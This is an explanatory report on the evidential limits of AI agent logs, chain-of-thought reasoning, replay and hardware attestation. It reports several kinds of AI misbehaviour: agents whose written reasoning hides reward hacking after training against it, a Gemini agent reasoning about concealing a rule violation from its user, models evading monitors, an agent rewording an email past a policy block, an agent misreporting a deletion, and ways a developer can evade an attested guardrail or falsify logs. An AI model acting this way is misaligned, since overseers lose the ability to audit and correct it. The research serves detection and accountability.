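Dai and colleagues tested whether someone can spot a false or incomplete record by reading it closely. They used records from 140 runs, in which five coding harnesses, all using Claude Sonnet 5, each attempted fourteen tasks twice. The readers were three language models and a panel of human volunteers. Each reader received the harness's record, the output of a failing test from before the run, and the final change to the code.

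The records helped the models identify the fault that the agent had worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 named it correctly in 91% of runs with the records, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of them exceeded 17% with only the final code. Five people each read one record per task, and a majority of them named the fault correctly in 11 of the 14 tasks.

The models were much worse at judging the evidence for their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether each was corroborated, meaning that it was something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule checked who had written each passage. Claude labelled 87% of its evidence as corroborated, while the rule classed 69% as corroborated. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Five people judged a sample of 100 quotations and agreed with the rule on 82.

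The rule itself was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, and all of that material was either the test output or the code change. These can show what was wrong and what the code became, but the readers depended on the harness for everything in between.

In the harder test, the readers had to recognise an altered record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 of the records and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. They improved the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then saw one version at a time.

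| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged many clean ones. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, 100 of them altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag 85 altered records and about 375 clean ones, while Claude would flag 49 altered and 47 clean. Neither list would be much use without another way to check the records on it. These rates are for careful alterations, and clumsy ones should be easier to catch.

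Omissions made when the log was written were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues showed Claude and DeepSeek the aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account of the run. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than those with a missing reply, 11 of 14 compared with 8 of 14.

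The invented test report was easier to catch because the record contained no matching test output. Claude flagged it all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. Whether a reader notices a false entry can therefore depend on whether they were told to look for one.

### What a seal would have caught

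The 115 alterations in the reading test were changes to finished records, the kind of change seals are meant to detect. If an outside party had held a hash of each original, a comparison requiring no skill would have exposed all 115 and flagged none of the originals. No reader came close to that accuracy.

Sealing a log with frequent checkpoints also forces a dishonest operator to falsify the record at or near the time of the event, usually before it knows that anyone will ask about it. This is much harder when the harness writes thousands of routine entries a day. Without a seal, the operator could wait until a client complains and then edit the relevant entry. In many disputes, the operator was honest or merely careless at the time and acquired a motive to change the record later. A checkpoint held elsewhere is strong evidence of whether it did so.

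A log can be sealed and still let an operator delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted content itself, so the operator can permanently erase old content. The chain will still verify and show that the entry existed and what the service decided.

None of this helps an auditor find the calls that SWE-agent dropped, because they were never logged. To find them, the auditor needs a record of the run from a source other than the harness.

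### A second record for comparison

Dai and colleagues obtained such an account by running each harness in a sandbox that kept its own ledger. The sandbox recorded events at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logged the processes that ran and the files that changed. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

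A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It counted any model traffic in the ledger that was missing from the record as an omission, and anything in the record without a counterpart in the ledger as an invention or a rewrite. In the 28 runs where aider wrote a false record, the program found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented statements.

The comparison needs exemptions because harnesses also record text that never passes to or from the model. For example, when a run ends, the last tool's output stays in the record but does not go back to the model, so a strict comparison would report it as invented. The final list had seven exemptions, each based on an entry's position or its relation to other entries, not on its wording, because a harness that falsifies the record could copy any exempt phrase.

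The exemptions greatly reduced false alarms. In one test the program read 115 altered records from runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro, one at a time and without the originals. It found 109 of the alterations: 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. With only the three exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, compared with one when it used the full list. They had written part of that list after seeing these records, so the lower figure is not a fair estimate of the false alarm rate on new records.

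Dai and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test with GPT-5.5 and three of the harnesses, and set every rule and exemption before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean records, but these were real omissions of calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules were not too lenient, they also compared 199 clean records from the two tests with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

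In two more harnesses, run later under the same rules, 52 of 56 alterations were detected, with no false alarms in 56 clean records. The 52 includes the omissions in one harness's database records. The original scoring script could not read those records properly, so Dai and colleagues decoded them and recounted the omissions. Zero false alarms in 140 records is a good result, though a true false-alarm rate of around 2% could easily produce it.

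An exemption for shortened outputs caused one of the four misses. A harness had stored a long test output in shortened form, and the alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a copy of it. The program detected the mismatch but dismissed it because of the exemption.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one invented entry to each of 100 records without being detected. All 65 attempts to insert new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the rules required only that the text had occurred at some point. A stricter version of the rules, repaired after the first 50 records, caught every attempt on the second 50, including the 19 that reused a sentence. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness; the original rules had flagged none of them.

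The overhead was modest. The proxy added about one millisecond to each call. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but the way Dai and colleagues stored it, it took up 2.78 times as much space as those records.

### What the second record can miss

The ledger covers only what passes through the two points it monitors. It has no independent source for the prompts that the harness writes, so the comparison cannot detect an invented entry there. For a run's last tool output, it holds only the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was of this kind.

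A harness can also give the same false result to the model and the record. In a further 14 runs, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to report a failed test to both as passed. The false result then also appeared in the ledger's model traffic, so the two accounts agreed. The process monitor had logged the true exit code, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test failed. The monitor raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. A second writer that watches only the model's traffic would have missed all 11 false reports.

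The method also assumes that the harness cannot bypass the proxy. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the sandbox blocked every other network route, and no outside connection succeeded. An operator relying on such a ledger in normal use would need the same restriction, which may be hard to maintain for an agent that browses the web or calls many outside services.

The largest remaining assumption is that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. An operator that controls both the harness and the ledger can alter both, and a checkpoint only prevents later changes. The model provider may hold an independent copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An AI company that runs its own agent on its own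 model holds both copies, so this check cannot reassure a customer who distrusts that company.

All of these tests used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, where the effects that matter are changed files and finished processes. Dai and colleagues did not test agents that send email or move money, for which the second writer would have to be at the mail gateway or the payment system.

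## What can a complete and accurate log still not show?

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide loan applications and accurately logs every prompt, tool call and reply. An independent writer has confirmed each entry. The log still may not show a refused applicant why the agent refused them, or whether it would have accepted someone similar. It also may not show a regulator what followed from the agent's decisions, or whether the employee who approved the refusal understood it.

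### Written reasoning is another output

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A log that includes this text may still not explain the refusal. A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, just as it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes what produced the decision. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes to any question about prime numbers, whatever steps it has written first. A log could record those steps exactly without showing why the model answered yes.

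Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

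Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%). Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so the exact figures depend on the method used. The bank's investigator has a harder task than these researchers, who knew which influence to look for.

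The answer a user sees reveals less than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 hint-influenced responses for words that referred to the hint. These words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of responses, and in neither in 11.8%. A log of answers alone would therefore contain these words in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for a log that also kept the reasoning. However, a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted following it.

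### When training changes what the model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers score a model's attempts at tasks during training, and the model sometimes learns a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

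Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the scoring penalty caused the fall. Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen.

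*CoT Monitoring* reports a similar pattern in earlier OpenAI experiments. A little training against a monitor of the reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intent while they continued to cheat. Leaving the reasoning out of the scoring may not prevent this. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalizing a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also stopped it from mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

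OpenAI and Anthropic have made mistakes similar to Google's. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the models that scored answers in some of OpenAI's recent training could also read the reasoning, and Anthropic has accidentally graded the reasoning of at least three models. OpenAI became less concerned about its own incidents after examining its evidence, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Still, an investigator who does not know how a model was trained may draw the wrong conclusion from its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

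### Why investigators should read it anyway

A model's reasoning can be useful even when it doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. The model recognised in its reasoning that its instructions contained a rule and that it had a way to comply, but it broke the rule and reasoned about how to conceal this from the user. Its reply did not disclose the violation.

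A model's written reasoning may not remain useful evidence. The subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls it a "fragile opportunity". *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes tests to track how informative a model's reasoning is, because changes in training or further scaling could make it less so. In 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" on this measure for GPT-6 Astra from its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so, but that it was less likely overall than GPT‑5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

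In the loan case, a mention of the applicant's sex in the reasoning would give the investigator a lead, but the lack of a mention would be much weaker evidence that sex played no part. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 biases in five language models and found that bias in the reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the output, with a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

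### The applicant who never applied

Some faults are visible only when someone compares transcripts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", they sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a superficially coherent argument each time.

Computer scientists distinguish between rules that one run can break and rules about sets of runs. A run is the sequence of events in one execution of a system. A property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if every run the system could produce is in that set. "No external email without a grant" is a property. Another example, from Nian and colleagues, is that no external network call may follow access to a certain class of data unless the data has first been sanitised. If a complete and accurate log shows one run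 that a property does not permit, the system has broken that rule.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that only watches a run and halts it before a violation can enforce only properties, and only those whose violation occurs at a definite point and cannot be undone by later events. Many checks on agents are of this kind. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviews work that expresses compliance policies as functions of the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. Such a policy can stop a forbidden email, but it cannot show what the agent would have done with a different application.

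Michael Clarkson and Schneider used the term hyperproperty for a rule about the set T as a whole. One example is the rule that applicants who differ only in sex must receive the same decision. Write x(t) for the application in run t and d(t) for the decision. The rule then requires, for every pair of runs t and t′ in T:

if x(t) and x(t′) differ only in sex, then d(t) = d(t′).

It takes two runs to violate this rule, and the refused applicant's log contains only one.

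Suppose she earns €28,000 a year. One system refuses everyone who earns less than €30,000. Another refuses women who earn less than €30,000 but men only if they earn less than €25,000. Both could produce the same log for her application, though only the second breaks the rule. Zhao's same-records lemma implies that no sound decision rule can determine from that log whether the bank's system treats men and women alike.

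The logs of all the bank's applicants would show a violation if the agent had accepted a man whose application was otherwise identical to the woman's, provided that the system had not changed in between. But real applicants rarely match on every other detail. If the investigator finds no such pair, the agent may still break the rule for future applicants. Approval rates for thousands of men and women can reveal a general pattern, but they cannot establish what would have happened to this woman had she been a man.

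### Running the case again

An investigator can try to create the missing run. They first restore the model, prompt, tools and settings from the day of the refusal and resubmit the original application to see whether the agent still refuses it. They then submit it again with only the applicant's sex changed and compare the decisions. If the agent consistently accepts the altered application, the investigator has evidence of unequal treatment that the original log could not provide.

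Replay can also test a suspected reason for a model's behaviour more directly than reading the model's explanation can. The experiments with hints work similarly, comparing answers to the same question with and without the hint. When Anthropic's researchers investigated transcripts of models misbehaving, they treated the written reasoning cautiously and also looked at how the behaviour changed in similar runs or in runs with some element removed.

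An investigator may find it hard to change only one input, such as an applicant's sex. Her first name may also indicate her sex, as may a reference letter that calls her "she". Changing only the sex marked on the form makes the application contradict itself, but if the investigator also changes the name and the letter, any difference in the decision might be due to the name.

Randomness is another difficulty. Operators often let a model choose its words partly at random, and Wu and Xu's experiments showed that batch size alone can change a model's next token. Suppose the agent treats both versions of the application identically, refusing each 30% of the time. A single run of each version would still give different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the investigator needs many runs. With 100 runs of each version, a difference in refusal rates of less than about 13 percentage points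 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each, the threshold is about 4 points.

A replay tests the system that the investigator can restore, which may not be the one that made the decision. As the Claude Code complaints showed, an operator can change how a product behaves without changing the model's weights. If the bank rents its model from another company, that company may have updated it without notice or withdrawn the old version. Version numbers in the log help the investigator identify the right version, but someone must also have kept a working copy.

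A log can also identify the rules a system applied without preserving them. In the AIREP protocol, a record names the policy behind a decision but need not include an exact copy of the version used. Abak therefore warns that recomputing a record's hashes is not the same as re-evaluating the decision under the policy in force at the time.

Agents also depend on outside services, and a credit agency might reply differently in June than it did in March. The investigator can use the logged replies instead of contacting the services, which also prevents the replay from sending real emails or moving money. But the altered application may lead the agent to make a request it did not make originally, and the log will have no reply to it. The investigator then has to invent a plausible reply or query the live service, and the replay no longer reproduces the conditions of the original run.

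### From instruction to effect

A log can describe everything that happened inside the bank's systems and still leave open what happened outside them. AIREP keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the execution of that instruction and its effect. Suppose the agent approves another applicant's loan of €10,000 and the bank tells a payment service to transfer the money:

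| AIREP record | What it reports in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent approved the loan | Whether the bank sent a payment instruction |
| Control | The bank sent the instruction, or the payment service received it | Whether the service acted on it |
| Execution | The service made the transfer, failed to make it or suppressed it | Whether the money reached the applicant |
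| Effect | An observer saw the money in the applicant's account | Whether the bank was right to lend it |

Abak treats sending and receiving as separate facts because the bank can report only that it sent the instruction. If the payment service has supplied no record of receiving it, AIREP reports the evidence as missing and does not treat delivery as failed. The protocol also compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the executed action. If the bank authorised €10,000 and the service reported a transfer of €1,000, the hashes would differ. Matching hashes show that the two records describe the same action, but not that the transfer took place.

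Under AIREP, an effect record must state whether the observer was the component that carried out the action, an independent party, or unknown. This matters in cases like that of Ash, the agent that reported that a secret email had been deleted when it was still in the provider's mailbox. AIREP is experimental, but an operator could apply the same distinctions in any log format.

The effect of an action may not be obvious even when the log describes the action exactly. Koch and Wellbrock cite WebGuard, a benchmark in which leading models predicted the outcomes of actions on websites with less than 60% accuracy. Newer models may do better, but the result illustrates why a record of a click is a poor substitute for a record of what the website did next.

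A log cannot record what would have happened if the decision had been different. If an accepted borrower misses payments, the bank has some evidence that it should not have lent the money. But its log will never show whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

### What an approval shows

Suppose the bank requires an employee to approve each refusal. A well-designed log can show which account gave the approval, when, and for which application. It cannot show whether the employee read the application, understood the agent's recommendation or felt free to reject it, because an employee who clicks "approve" without looking can leave the same entries as one who studies every file.

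Timing is a limited check on whether an employee read what they approved. If they approved a forty-page file two seconds after opening it, they almost certainly did not read it first. But an interval of twenty minutes is weak evidence that they did, because they may have been doing something else. A long run of approvals is just as ambiguous. An employee who approved all 400 of an agent's refusals may have been supervising a very reliable agent, or may have stopped checking its work.

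Even an attentive employee can judge only what the software displays. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewords an email after a policy check blocks its first attempt to send it. A person then approves the new version. A complete log includes the blocked attempt, so an auditor can later ask whether the rewording was a way around the policy. But the person who approved the email may not have known about the first version.

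The agent's account may also leave out what the employee most needs to know. An employee who saw only the Gemini agent's reply would not have learned that the agent had knowingly broken a rule. If the operator logs exactly what appeared on the approver's screen, an auditor can tell what information the approver had, but not how much of it they took in.

People can miss problems even when looking for them is their whole task. The human panel in Dai and colleagues' experiment missed most of the altered records. The bank could test how carefully its employees check by adding applications with known errors to their normal work and counting how many they stop. The regulator would have more reason to trust the approvals of an employee who caught 45 out of 50 than those of one who caught five. The test would measure an employee's usual care, but it could not show whether they had understood the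 refusal now in dispute.

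## What does a hardware attestation prove about a running AI system?

To replay a decision, an investigator first needs to know which system made it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that a correctly signed log can list a different model from the one the operator ran. A hardware attestation provides separate evidence of which software a machine loaded. With some additional design work, it can also link that software to a test score or a particular answer.

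### From a challenge to a verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, defines the roles in an attestation. It is informational, so it describes roles and messages but no protocol that products must follow. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence for the relying party, which decides whether to trust the machine. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider states which measurements to expect from approved software. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

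Take again the hospital that wants to send patient records to an AI service on a rented server, and suppose that it does its own checking. The server is the attester, and the hospital is both relying party and verifier:

1. The server loads the service's program into a TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the program to get the measurement m. Many machines do this in layers: the firmware measures the next piece of software before starting it, that piece measures the one after it, and so on.
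3. The hospital sends a challenge n, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs m and n, together with a short piece of data d that the program supplies.
5. The hospital checks the signature by following a chain of signatures from the chip's key up to a key that the maker has published.
6. The hospital checks that n is the number it sent, and that m equals the reference value for the approved program.

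Without the challenge, the operator could load the approved program once, save the attestation and present it again after loading something else. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs can only read a clock outside the protected area, so the time it gives can't be trusted.

The data d links the attestation to the conversation that follows. The program can create a key pair inside the TEE and put the public key in d. If the hospital encrypts its records with that key, only the attested program can read them. Without this link, the operator could get a valid attestation from one machine and send the records to another.

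### What follows if every check passes

The hospital can conclude that a genuine TEE of a certain make had loaded software with the measurement m, and that it signed this statement after the hospital chose n. Even this modest conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The maker issued signing keys only to genuine chips, and nobody has extracted one.
- The hardware measures software correctly and keeps the rest of the machine out.
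- The reference value belongs to a program that someone competent has examined.
- Whoever did the checking did it honestly.

The last assumption is easy for the hospital, which checks the attestation itself. Other customers may rely on an outside verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passport model, in which the machine gets a verdict from a verifier and shows it to each customer, as a traveller shows a passport. A customer then has to trust the verifier as well as the chip maker, and gains little if the operator runs the verifier.

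The hospital can learn more if the program also puts a hash of its input and reply in the attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes a public program f that takes an input x and a secret s, such as a developer's private prompt, and produces the reply r = f(x, s). The program then sets d = Hash(x, r). Anyone can read the code to check that f computes d only from the real input and reply. A valid attestation therefore shows that f produced r from x, without revealing s. The inference fails if a flaw in f lets someone else choose d.

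Sokolov used the same technique to tie an attestation to an agent's log, and tested it on a software emulator of a TPM, a chip that stores measurements as a computer starts up. The signed data included a fresh challenge and the hash of the outcome in the agent's record. The verifier accepted the honest case and reported a mismatch when Sokolov changed the value standing in for the model. It also rejected an old attestation sent in reply to a new challenge, and a forged outcome presented with a valid attestation. These results show that the protocol works as designed, but a test on an emulator can't show how well real hardware resists tampering.

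Sokolov treats which platform ran and whether the agent had permission to act as separate questions. If the law firm's agent emailed a contract to a newspaper without permission, it would break the firm's policy even if the hardware had correctly attested its software. An attestation also does not show that an answer is good. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for systems that score grant applications, and warns that a poorly trained model would produce poor scores with valid attestations.

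### Linking a test score to a later answer

The provider of an AI model doesn't want to give an auditor the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. Users also can't tell whether the model that answers them is the one that was tested.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems by putting the weights and the tests together in a TEE that neither side can read. They designed three protocols:

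- **Preparation.** This step is optional. The provider encrypts its full model M and sends it to a TEE, where a program compresses it into a smaller version, M_q, by storing the weights at lower precision. An attestation links Hash(M) to Hash(M_q).
- **Audit.** A fresh TEE receives M_q from the provider and the test code and data from the auditor, all encrypted. It runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither party's files can interfere with the rest of the program. It then publishes the score R and an attestation in a public log.
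- **Inference.** Another TEE fetches the earlier attestations, loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. It answers the user's prompt p with a reply x, and signs Hash(M), p, x and R together.

A user who checks the last attestation has evidence of which model produced the reply and which score goes with it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such evidence in court to show that an audited model was driving at the time of an accident. The protocols would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

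According to the text, the audit's attestation binds the score to the model and the test. In the pseudocode, however, the signed data contains only the hashes of the model and the test, and the TEE publishes the score separately. If a developer followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could replace the unsigned score on its way to the log. Adding the score to the signed data would prevent this.

The test stays secret, so users see only its hash. They can't check whether it measures something useful, so they have to trust the auditor and any regulator that approved it. No attestation can show whether a good score predicts good behaviour later.

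### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves ("enclave" is another word for TEE). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic content. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

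| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

In *Attestable Audits*, running in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as running on the same number of cores without one, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. Running on ordinary processors without an enclave cost about 21.7 times as much as running on the GPU. In its introduction and conclusion, the paper gives 21.7 as the ratio of the enclave's cost to the GPU's, but by the prices in its table that ratio is about 48 ($5.80 against $0.12).

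Most of the overhead therefore came from running without a GPU, not from the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues expect an implementation on GPUs that support TEEs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The prototype would take about 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens, which is tolerable for a small set of carefully written tests but not for a busy chatbot.

### When a smaller model takes the test

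The full model M may not fit in the TEE that runs the audit, so the preparation step lets the provider audit the compressed model M_q and then deploy M. Schnabl and colleagues say this step lets the provider convince others that the audit of M_q is a valid approximation.

The attestation shows that a known program compressed M into M_q, but not that the two models behave alike. That has to be tested, and there is little evidence on it. Schnabl and colleagues compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model outside the enclave. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions scored 56.2% and 57.5% on the multiple-choice questions they answered in a valid format, and gave toxic replies to 2.4% and 2.2% of prompts. These scores are close, but both versions are compressed, so they don't show how either compares with the uncompressed model. The 16-bit model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on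 multiple choice than the 4-bit model in the enclave, but it also had a different input length limit.

The toxicity figures come from 12 toxic replies from one model and 11 from the other, out of 500 each. With so few, a measured rate of 2.4% is compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 4.1%. The two models may also have given toxic replies to different prompts, which the similar totals would not show. The provider also chooses the weights of M, so a dishonest provider could look for a model that behaves well when compressed and worse when uncompressed.

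A user who receives Hash(M) and R in one signed statement could easily assume that M earned the score. To rely on the score as evidence about M, the user would also need tests showing how closely M and M_q agree on the behaviour in question. Auditing M directly avoids this problem. Schnabl and colleagues say that a GPU with TEE support could run their model uncompressed, but that models too large for one GPU would still need the preparation step.

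### A filter that ran and missed

Jin and colleagues propose attesting a guardrail, software that checks an agent's messages and tool calls for unsafe or false content, instead of a model. Many developers say their agents use a guardrail, but users of a remote agent can't see whether it runs. In the proposed system, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper, then loads the developer's private agent into it. A user can then verify that a reply came from an agent running behind the declared guardrail.

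The prototype used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Jin and colleagues tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. Any sound use of hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the experiment tests the implementation more than the idea.

The guardrails and the replies took 25% to 38% longer in a TEE than outside one. For example, the average time to generate a reply to prompts from a set of toxic conversations rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Times varied widely between replies, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost only $0.19 per hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run the same agent.

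The content filter, Llama Guard 3, was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. It missed 46% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Unsafe messages that it missed would still come with a valid proof. A second guardrail, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements.

These averages may understate the risk from a malicious developer. The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can check its hash, so the developer can study the code and design an agent that gets around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while misleading its users. They say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

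Their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram has a smaller gap, because its attestation covers the agent's reply but not the user's question. A reply such as "Yes, that is safe" could therefore come with a valid attestation even if the agent had written it in answer to a different question. Including the question in d, as the general design allows, would close the gap.

### After the program has loaded

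The hardware measures a program when it loads, but the program keeps changing afterwards as it reads data, fills its memory and possibly loads further files. An attacker who finds a flaw may also be able to run their own code. None of this necessarily changes the measurement m. A fresh challenge may not reveal these changes either, because the hardware may put a new signature on the old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in an attestation may date from long before the signature, and that a machine's state can change immediately after it signs.

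In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, a company that serves models inside TEEs. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the incident to flawed software inside the TEE. Attestation could not have warned users about the flaw, because it identifies a flawed program as accurately as a sound one. Volunteer reviewers had noticed part of the weakness in August but missed the steps the attacker used.

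Designers can reduce the number of ways in which a running system can depart from the one that was measured. A measured program can hash whatever it loads later, as the inference protocol in *Attestable Audits* does with the model's weights. That protocol also starts a fresh enclave for each user session, so nothing that goes wrong in one session carries over to the next. Jin and colleagues recommend restricting the developer's private agent to text prompts that can't execute commands, because an agent able to run code inside the enclave might switch off the guardrail. Each of these measures depends on the measured program being free of serious flaws.

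### Prompts, data and outside services

An attestation covers only the parts of a deployed system that its designers chose to measure. Sokolov notes that many deployments don't yet measure even the model. Measuring only the weights would have missed all three changes behind the Claude Code complaints.

In Jin and colleagues' system, the measurement does not cover the developer's prompt, which is secret. The developer could rewrite the prompt, and later attestations would still verify. Users would know that the same guardrail was checking the agent but could not tell that the agent's instructions had changed.

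In Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications, the measurement includes the model's weights, the scoring criteria, the prompt template and the program that runs them. The system also hashes each application twice, once as submitted and once after removing hidden text that might contain instructions to the model. A signed bundle links these hashes to the scores. If an applicant appeals, an independent body could check that the agency applied the approved criteria to the file the applicant submitted. Bicakci has not built the system, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

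Outside services are harder to cover with an attestation. In the guardrail experiment, both GPT-5.1 and the Llama Guard filter ran on other companies' servers. The attested code shows which services the agent calls, and it can check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't show what software that service used to produce its reply. The fact-checking guardrail also relies on web searches. A valid attestation shows that the guardrail searched the web, but it doesn't show whether the pages it found were correct.

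### Where the reference value comes from

A measurement is a string of characters that is informative only once someone has matched it to a program. This works best when the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program and hash it. If they get m, they know which code to read. With closed software, a customer may have to trust the operator's claim that m belongs to a program that keeps no copies of prompts. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, argues that the security of Google's Private AI Compute is difficult to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor a program file to inspect.

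If the operator supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the operator loaded what it said it would load. Bicakci calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to keep the list of reference values. The design also requires the agency to sign the approved values in advance and publish them in a transparency log, so it can't quietly change its definition of an approved system after an applicant complains.

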